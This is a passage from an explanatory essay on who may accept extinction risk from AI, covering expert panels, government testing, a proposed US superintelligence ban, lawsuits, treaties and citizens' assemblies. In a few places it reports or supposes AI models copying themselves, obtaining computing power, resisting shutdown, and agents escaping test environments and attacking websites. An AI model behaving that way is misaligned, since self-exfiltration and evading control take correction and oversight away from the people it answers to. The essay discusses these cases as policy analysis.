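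The two AI panels overlap, so a government that consults both gets less than two separate opinions. Bengio leads both, at least two other members of the United Nations panel were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report for several of its points about risk. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so even a complete assessment from it would omit one way AI might kill a great many people.

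Neither panel has much access to private evidence. The United Nations panel says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Panels also have difficulty keeping up with the technology. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, but its first full report isn't due until 2027.

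### Government testing institutes

Some governments employ their own testers. The best known are at the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In one set of tests, reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, the institute looked at whether a model could spread copies of itself, which involved tasks such as obtaining computing power. Two models from Anthropic and OpenAI did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on the other tasks. Models at the time couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The two tested models are now far behind the best systems.

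Such a test measures whether a model can do something when a tester asks it to. To turn the result into a probability of extinction, one would also need to know how likely it is that a model tries to spread without being asked, that it has the access it needs, that nobody stops it, and that everyone dies as a result. The institute's tests therefore can't show that a system is 10% likely to kill everyone, and the British government said when it founded the institute that they were not meant to certify any system as safe.

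The institute also depends on companies' cooperation, and in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Where the institute does have access, its tests could help with narrower questions, such as settling forecasts about early signs of a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking abilities that would come before such a loss, such as a model's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools for measuring safety.

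### A public scientist's 50%

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, much higher than Amodei's figure, and called for a pause in development. He had already left the institute, so the figure is his own and not the British government's.

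The British government doesn't raise money by selling AI models, so the views Irving formed there are hard to dismiss as advertising. His figure is weaker evidence that developers are underestimating the danger, because he worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute and belongs to the same small professional world as Hubinger and Amodei. An institute that studies AI risk also attracts worried people, just as a company's safety team does. Irving is also only one person, and his former colleagues may hold quite different views.

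Irving's explanation of his 50% figure is more useful than the figure itself. He says he is "not claiming precision" and uses 50% to highlight that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course. Irving is one of the few people who have seen both the companies' research and a government's tests from the inside. If he still thinks the basic questions are open, better access alone probably won't settle the probability.

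Open questions don't by themselves imply a 50% risk, though. Irving writes that survival depends on what AI systems can do, what motivates them and how people act. Suppose each of these independently has a 50% chance of going badly. If everyone dies only when all three go badly, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If any one of them is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.125 = 87.5%. Anyone who estimates about 50% has therefore made a judgement about how the questions combine, which another expert would want to examine.

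In Lohn's terms, Irving's 50% seems to reflect ignorance more than a known chance. A government should treat that as a reason to find out more and keep its options open, which is roughly what he recommends.

### Scholars from other fields

People outside AI usually have fewer ties to the industry, but they have to learn the subject first. In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers described his attempt to learn it. Jacob Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal that summer and immediately announced that he was moving from mathematics to AI safety. He asked Gowers to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be.

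He describes the debate as a stack of layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of first, the next contains the usual replies, and the one above contains the replies to those. He admits that until recently his own doubts came from the bottom layer. In January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released, he told Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. A common reply is that a chess program has no feelings about winning but still defends its queen.

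An argument can look decisive to any outside judge who hasn't heard the next reply, and a newcomer to the debate can't tell how many replies remain. A newcomer's judgment also depends on what they have read. Gowers wrote his post largely as a reaction to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and someone who read only that book would know their replies better than their critics' replies. He also says that many others have probably had the same thoughts, so his worry is not new evidence in the way that a new experiment would be.

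A judge who owns no shares in an AI company can still badly want the estimate to be low, so Gowers's financial independence didn't make him impartial. He had put off reading about the risk because he was afraid of the responsibilities it might bring. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

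He also argues for action in a way that doesn't depend on the total probability of extinction. If mathematicians could lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average, whether the total was 5% or 50%, although nobody can check the 0.1 figure either.

Other mathematicians are more confident about what they can judge. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Ben Green (2026) says that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is a reason to be very worried. The organisers were strict about independence, so Terence Tao, who supports the letter, couldn't sign it because he has worked with the AI industry.

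They are well placed to judge the speed, having watched AI solve problems in their own field, but not whether people will be able to control it. The letter asked the Society to declare an AI "emergency", and its response seems to have been a conference, according to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

### Whether experts can leave values out

Both international panels leave policy to governments. This follows an established view that experts should estimate the probability of harm and politicians should decide how much harm is acceptable. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended that federal agencies separate the two tasks, so that a wish to permit or ban a chemical would not affect the estimate of how dangerous it was. The division also suits a democracy because it leaves decisions about acceptable harm to people whom voters can remove from office.

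The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

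Price's rule about worse disasters is similar, but it concerns what to do about a probability, so an expert could accept the rule and still keep values out of the estimate. Richard Jeffrey defended that position in 1956, replying to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses because they can report a probability and let others weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

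Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the problem can arise well before anyone states a conclusion. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from dioxin-exposed rats three times between 1978 and 1990, and their tumour counts differed. Wrongly calling a borderline slide cancerous could lead to needless regulation, and wrongly calling it harmless could endanger people's health. A pathologist who is unsure may lean towards the mistake that seems less serious.

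The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government will ban any model that tries to escape in more than 1% of tests, and an independent panel runs 1,000 tests. In four of them, the model plainly tries to copy itself to an outside computer. In another 16, it copies some files, which could be an escape attempt or a clumsy backup. Everyone on the panel thinks each unclear case has a 25% chance of being an escape attempt.

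If the experts must label every case, their labels will depend on which mistake they think is worse. Let a missed attempt be k times as bad as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that a case is an attempt. Labelling it as one is then the better choice if

p × k > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + k).

An expert who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad (k = 1) needs a probability above 50% to label something an attempt, and so labels none of the 16 as attempts. If the expert instead thinks a missed attempt is nine times as bad as the other mistake (k = 9), a probability of 10% is enough, and the expert labels all 16 as attempts.

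| Treatment of the 16 unclear cases | Attempts counted | Reported rate | Result under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None labelled as attempts (k = 1) | 4 | 0.4% | Allowed |
| All labelled as attempts (k = 9) | 20 | 2% | Banned |
| Each counted as a quarter of an attempt | 8 | 0.8% | Allowed |

The first two experts have seen the same tests and hold the same beliefs about every case, but one reports a rate five times the other's. A minister who saw only the two rates would think the experts disagreed about the model.

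Jeffrey would recommend the approach in the last row. The experts report their probabilities, and the government allows for the greater harm of missed attempts when it sets the limit. If the government has already chosen a strict limit for that reason, an expert who labels all 16 cases as attempts is counting the same caution twice. This is a good reason to ask experts for probabilities instead of verdicts.

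Some value judgements remain. The test records don't fix the figure at exactly 25%. If anything from 10% to 50% is defensible, the rate could be anywhere from 0.56% to 1.2%, so it could be above or below the limit. The experts could study the records for longer, but they would have to decide when to stop, and that depends on how much a mistake would matter. They can at least publish the records and the range so that other people can use their own numbers.

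Analysts have far more room for such choices with extinction, because nobody can run 1,000 tests of it. For example, Lohn suggests that an analyst might treat an expert as only 30% reliable. This changes a confident estimate of [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], where the three numbers are certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability is still 20%, but the Plausibility of catastrophe rises from 20% to 76%. Somebody has to choose the reliability figure, and an analyst who fears missing a disaster has a motive to choose a low one.

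Douglas argues in her later work that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but must never take the place of evidence. The philosopher Gregor Betz suggested in 2013 that scientists can avoid relying on values by hedging their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. Bengio and colleagues do something like this when they write that expert opinion varies greatly. Hardly anyone could dispute that statement, but it is of little use to a government that has to set a limit.

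Values can also affect the choice of what to estimate. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that much research on existential risk assumes a contested ideal in which humanity's proper future involves very advanced technology and vast numbers of people. Suppose two experts both expect a 5% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that humanity lives on comfortably but never develops much further. If only one of them regards the second future as ruined, that expert reports a 15% risk of existential catastrophe and the other reports 5%. This objection applies much more to Christiano's 46% for a ruined future than to Hubinger's figure, because whether all humans are dead doesn't depend on anyone's ideals.

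Cremer and Kemp also complain that the people who study these risks are few and unrepresentative. They want the field to include people with other values and to answer to the public. A more varied panel might notice dangers and assumptions the current experts miss, and it would have a better claim to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. It would still need the companies' evidence to estimate how likely those outcomes are.

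## Legislatures, courts and citizens' assemblies as decision-makers

Experts can estimate a risk, but accepting or refusing it for everyone else requires a body with some claim to act for them. Legislators can claim this authority because people elected them, judges because the law requires them to answer the cases brought to them, and members of a citizens' assembly because they were chosen by a lottery that could have picked anyone. No such body has yet decided whether developers may run a risk of extinction, though in the autumn of 2026 campaigners put the question to the US Congress and a court in San Francisco.

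### A ban proposed in Congress

On 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," Sanders said (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying such systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

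Congress has a good claim to decide this for Americans, who can vote its members out, and it has police and courts to enforce its decision. It also has more freedom than a court to act on figures that nobody can verify. The US Supreme Court held in 1993 that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore restrict AI models on the basis of Hubinger's post, unless judges treated the models as protected speech, which would require better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that Congress can pass a valid law and still owe people a better justification. An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, relies on developers' warnings. Its first finding is that "leading experts and industry leaders" have warned of catastrophic consequences.

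The new bill bans a type of system instead of a level of risk, so it mostly avoids probabilities but depends heavily on how that type is defined. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that models already on sale do this. The department might then have to supervise the destruction of products that a billion people use, which is probably not what the sponsors intend. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to the danger people fear, but someone would have to judge whether a system had this ability, and no safe test could show it directly.

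Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill will lapse when the new members take their seats in January unless someone reintroduces it, and President Trump could veto it. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Hendrix also found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Those results give Congress a reason to act, but they aren't a mandate for this bill, because polls give only a broad idea of what people think of particular proposals (Frazier 2026, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*). Someone who wants slower progress may still oppose sending researchers to prison.

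### Two requests to governments

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter had 1,134 signatures at first, including Amodei's, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

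The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development later, though people often describe the letter as a call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The signatories were right to go to a government, since a few thousand employees have no standing to set the pace for everyone. But the letter doesn't specify a level of risk at which anyone should use those means, so a company can support it without slowing down.

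The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Development would stop until somebody made a case for going on, whereas under the letter it continues until somebody makes a case for slowing down.

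If approval requires both public support and scientific consensus, specialists alone cannot accept the risk for everybody, and voters attracted by the promise of a cure for cancer cannot approve something most scientists think is deadly.

The statement doesn't specify how to tell whether either condition has been met. A consensus on the probability of extinction looks far off, because AI researchers' answers range from 0% to 70%. Scientists might still agree that a particular safety argument was sound, as physicists did about the Large Hadron Collider. Their agreement would be less reliable if most of the relevant specialists worked for the companies that wanted to proceed. Public buy-in could mean a poll, an election or a referendum, and the statement doesn't specify whether the public is that of one country or of the whole world.

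### Whether one country can decide for the world

A country needs much less authority to refuse the risk than to accept it. If Congress banned superintelligence in the United States, people in Indonesia would face no new danger from American laboratories. They might wait longer for some cures, but countries often decline to permit a technology, and Indonesia would remain free to develop superintelligence. If Congress instead accepted a 5% chance of extinction, it would accept that risk for Indonesians too. Sanders's remark about people throughout the world determining the future is therefore a stronger argument against American permission than against an American ban. Bostrom's warning that a pause could move the work to less careful developers concerns the results of a ban rather than who may impose one.

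International law has a rule for dangers that cross borders, but it fits extinction risk from AI badly. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury in another, if the case is of serious consequence and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Farmers could point to scorched trees, but a government that complained about Hubinger's 10% could offer only forecasts. Extinction could be established by that standard only after it had happened, when no tribunal would be left to hear the case.

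Court orders can also be difficult to enforce. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The court issued an interim order telling France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and went on testing that summer and the next. It then announced that it would test underground, and the court closed the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful. Diplomatic pressure and public anger may have done more than the order, and a superintelligence project might not allow two years for such pressure to work.

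A treaty avoids some of this because each country agrees to be bound. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, and that "we can do that again now". Under their 1987 treaty, each side destroyed a whole class of missiles and let the other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Training runs are harder to count than missiles. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies would let outsiders check everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

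Whether the two governments would keep such a deal depends on what each thinks it could gain by breaking it. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game in which each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang disagree and compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather have a share of the stag and would leave only out of fear that the others will leave first.

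Suppose the table shows how much a government values each result.

| Choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 7 | 4 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. In the stag hunt, slowing down is better if

10p > 7p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 4/7, or about 57%.

If inspections raised a government's confidence that its rival would comply from 40% to 80%, the government would change its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, racing is better however likely the rival is to comply, so inspections would achieve nothing unless the treaty also punished cheating.

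Whether governments are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on whether they believe the developers' figures. Suppose a joint slowdown is safe and worth 10 to each country, while a country that races alone gains 12 if all goes well and nothing if the technology kills everyone. Racing alone is then worth 12 × (1 − r), where r is the risk of extinction, which is less than 10 once r passes about 17%. A president who believed Amodei's 25%, and took it as a figure for extinction, would be in a stag hunt, while one who thought the risk was 1% would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang are therefore right that this is a stag hunt only if the leaders in Washington and Beijing are worried enough, and Trump doesn't sound as if he is.

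Even a treaty between the United States and China would cover only about a fifth of the world's people. That wouldn't matter if they agreed to stop, since each country would be restricting its own developers. But if they agreed that a 2% risk of extinction was acceptable, they would be accepting it for the other four fifths as well. The United Nations General Assembly includes almost every country, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. Its resolutions on such matters aren't binding, and many of the governments that vote there never won a free election. At present no government or international body has good authority to accept a risk of extinction for humanity.

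### The suit of 12 November

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. The evidence in the opening paragraphs is weaker than that claim. It includes Amodei's 25%, a 2015 remark by Altman that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon",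 and a Google DeepMind paper that mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Only Amodei gave odds, and he gave them for things going "really, really badly". The plaintiffs add that, according to him, this threat includes a large biological attack, but they cite a news report from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the number.

The statements are still useful to plaintiffs in court. California's rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a defendant's own words against it. The state's supreme court has also told judges to exclude speculative expert testimony, so a hired expert who offered 25% with no reasoning might not be allowed to testify. Amodei's estimate could be admitted anyway, because he runs one of the companies, Anthropic. It would be evidence that he took the danger seriously, which matters if the plaintiffs have to prove what Anthropic knew, but not that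 the danger is 25%. Anthropic had told investors that its statements about risk might be used this way. To rebut Amodei's estimate, its lawyers might have to argue in public that it means very little.

The suit uses California's unfair competition law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Plaintiffs can use this law to sue over breaches of other laws, and here they rely on public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger public health or interfere with people's use of their property. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite future harm as well as past incidents, including AI agents that escaped from test environments and attacked government websites.

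The plaintiffs need legal standing before a judge considers any of this. Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under this statute on behalf of the public. Voters then limited it to people who have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging. Even a well-founded fear of extinction doesn't qualify. The plaintiffs instead say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms AI threatens. In 2023, California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, but it required that the association had spent the time to protect its mission and not merely to prepare for the lawsuit.

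The nonprofits may therefore get a hearing on the survival of humanity because of what they paid their staff. That basis for a hearing would probably fail in a federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation can't create legal standing just by spending money to oppose something.

Winning would be much harder. Courts are reluctant to forbid an activity as a nuisance before it has done harm, unless the harm is very likely to follow. Judges in California can also decline to decide an unfair competition case that would require them to set complicated economic policy, as halting five of the world's largest AI developers certainly would. A single judge in San Francisco has no mandate from Americans in general, let alone from the world. Her authority comes from applying laws made by elected legislators and voters, who were not considering superintelligence when they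 made the unfair competition law.

Courts have sometimes ruled on dangers that nobody could measure. In the early 1970s the Reserve Mining company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos turned up in the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. A judge ordered the plant to close immediately. In 1975 an appeals court found that nobody could predict whether cancer rates would rise, and that the evidence supported only "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". It ruled that this concern justified making the company stop dumping, though not immediately, and gave it time to find a disposal site on land.

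A court could do something similar with AI by requiring outside supervision instead of a halt. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that the motion is still pending, and that after the filing OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether the lawsuit caused the pause. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Among other things, they want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No developer can do that today, so such an order would amount to a ban. State attorneys general have a better claim than a nonprofit to act for the public, since most of them are elected.

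No ruling in the November case seems to have been reported by early December. Meta declined to comment when the plaintiffs filed it, and the other companies did not respond at first.

### The collider in court

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii, asking the court to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider until there was a further safety review. They feared, among other things, that it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, the judge dismissed the case that September without deciding whether this could happen. The law they relied on covered only major federal actions, and the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and didn't control it. Protons had first circulated in the collider 16 days before the dismissal.

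An appeals court upheld the result in 2010 and added that Wagner lacked legal standing. It called the alleged harm a "speculative fear" and said that the destruction of the Earth could not be blamed on the American government's failure to write an environmental report. Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint the same year. It reasoned that a person who predicts a disaster, however large, must explain coherently how it could happen and address the evidence against it.

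The AI plaintiffs are in a stronger position than Wagner and Sancho. They have sued the companies that build the technology, in the state where most of them are based, under a law with a different test for legal standing. The collider's physicists had published detailed arguments that it was safe, while Anthropic's head of alignment science has said publicly that his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. AI systems have also already broken into computers, whereas no collider had made a black hole.

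But the collider suits also show that a question of this kind can easily end up with no court able to decide it. The American judges could not control a machine in Switzerland and France, and CERN, which runs it, is an international body with immunity from most lawsuits in those countries. Similarly, an order from a court in San Francisco wouldn't bind developers in China.

The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges can rule on the risk of a physics experiment without deciding the physics themselves. They can ask questions that courts ask all the time, such as whether the people who assessed the risk stood to gain from the experiment, whether they were under pressure to approve it, and how often similar assessments had turned out wrong. That approach suits AI well, because no judge can check whether an estimate of 25% is right, but a judge could find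 out who at a company approved a model, what they had been told and what they stood to earn.

### A suit against slowing down

The developers also face a lawsuit for allegedly slowing AI development, which the November plaintiffs want them to do. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs say this could harm paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

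American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer customers, and a plaintiff who proves harm can collect three times the damages. But there has to be an agreement, and courts have held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove one, so several companies may each decide to slow down after reading one another's posts. The law also protects asking the government for regulation, so signing *Pacing the Frontier* should carry little antitrust risk.

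A real agreement to slow down for safety would carry more antitrust risk for the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the antitrust laws. Developers who agreed to delay a dangerous model could make a better argument than the engineers, since they would be limiting the hazard itself rather than competition on price, but they still couldn't be sure of winning.

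This weakens the excuse that a developer can't slow down alone, but also shows that it is partly true. A company can always stop by itself, but it can't safely arrange for its rivals to stop too unless Congress permits it or a regulator or judge orders it. If the November plaintiffs won, the companies would be obeying a court order, and the September plaintiffs would have much less to complain about. A developer that wants a joint slowdown therefore has a good reason to lobby for a law.

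### Citizens chosen by lottery

Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They hope the US and Chinese governments would both trust an assembly of ordinary people from everywhere more than they trust the companies' own evaluators. They and Andrew Sorota had already argued for choosing citizens at random in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

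A global assembly on climate change suggests how this could work. In 2021 its organisers picked 100 points on a world map at random, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local groups recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 people who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex and education. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters, and heard from experts before agreeing on a declaration. An assembly on AI could hear from Hubinger and LeCun, and from people with no connection to the industry.

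A hundred randomly chosen people can represent the majority view of billions if opinion isn't closely divided. If 30% of the world favoured launching superintelligence, a random group of 100 would contain a majority in favour only about once in 100,000 draws. If 48% favoured it, that would happen in about 31% of draws. In practice the draw is never truly random, because people can refuse. When Britain held a national climate assembly in 2020, it invited 30,000 households and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers allowed for this by selecting members partly on how worried they already were about the climate, and an AI assembly would have to do the same with worry about AI.

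Ordinary people can't settle whether the risk of extinction is 0.3% or 30%, so it may be better to ask them how much risk a society should bear. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to that judgment and poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. For emergencies, an assembly could agree in advance on what officials may do and later review whether they kept to it.

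This division of labour can work even when the experts disagree. The forecast probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 0.73% from the 2022 superforecasters, 2% from the expert panel and 6% from the AI models. If an assembly set a limit of 1 in 10,000, all three forecasts would exceed it, and the assembly could decide without knowing which was right. If the limit were 5%, only the AI models' forecast would exceed it, so the assembly would need a second rule, such as refusing permission unless every credible estimate was below the limit. The organisers would also have considerable power over the result, since they would choose whether the briefing used percentages or odds.

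AI companies could influence a citizens' assembly on AI, because its members would need to learn about the technology from people who understand it. In *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, a newsletter on citizens' assemblies, demnext notes that a handful of private firms hold most of that expertise. The danger is greater in the faster plan that Landemore proposes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026. She thinks a full global assembly may take too long, so she would begin by having AI companies' chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. Live online discussions would follow, then national assemblies, referendums and a concluding global assembly convened by the United Nations.

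Landemore acknowledges that the companies would control the models that summarised everyone's answers, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that such models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries it compared. She also says that chatbot users may not be representative. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would have no say until the later stages, and if superintelligence arrived quickly, there might be no later stages. She responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them, but extinction would leave no later generations to correct the mistake.

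The hardest objection to the authority of citizens' assemblies is that nobody votes for their members or can vote them out, so people on the losing side have less reason to accept an assembly's decisions than a parliament's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to temporary groups such as assemblies and more to the lasting publics through which citizens act together. Landemore, who doesn't claim that an assembly's results would be binding, compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Such influence builds slowly, and she knows that many signatories break the declaration daily.

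Assemblies have had most effect when an elected body took up their proposals. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens deliberated and recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion. Parliament then held a referendum, which gave the change its authority when 66% of voters approved it. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of an assembly's work, with 68% voting against the one on the family and 74% against the one on care. The government had changed the assembly's wording before the vote. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

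A town or country can copy the Irish model for AI. Local assemblies are a start, such as the one in Snohomish that Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* mentions. Copying the model globally isn't possible, because there is no world parliament to take up an assembly's proposals and no way to hold a global referendum on them. But governments don't know how much risk a fair sample of humanity would accept after thinking about it, and a global assembly might tell them. If that sample rejected the risk, a developer would find it much harder to claim that people would agree to it.

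### Leaving the decision to companies and markets

Some people think none of these bodies should decide. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A few months earlier, he had complained that the idea of AI killing everyone wasn't a testable hypothesis and that its supporters couldn't say what would disprove it.

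There are better arguments for markets than the one about murder. Officials get blamed when they approve something that harms people, but hardly anyone notices when they block something that would have helped, so they tend to be too cautious. Competing companies find out what works by trying many things at once, which no committee can do. A government strong enough to ban superintelligence everywhere would need to monitor every large computer, and it might decide to build a superintelligence for itself. People who fear a dictatorship that uses AI to rule have reason to prefer several rival developers to one state with a monopoly.

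Money and rivalry between countries are also reasons to expect resistance to a pause. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that companies and policymakers fear a slowdown would let China take the lead. These concerns would justify taking the risk only if a market crash or a Chinese lead were worse than a substantial chance of extinction.

Markets usually restrain dangerous companies through lost customers and lawsuits, as when a carmaker's brakes fail. But a developer can't lose more than it owns. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, which would put the deaths of eight billion people at about $100,000 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay about a hundred-thousandth of that, while its shareholders would receive their full share of the profits if all went well. So even an honest, well-run company would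 have a financial reason to take more risk than the public should want.

Developers would have no standing to accept the risk for other people even if a government would choose worse, as defenders of markets could argue. A poor decision by someone without authority is no better because an official would probably have made a poor one too. Some governments may well choose worse, which is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers and make it answer to voters and courts. Andreessen's complaint about testing also applies to his own claim, since nobody can yet test whether slowing AI down would cause more deaths than it prevented.
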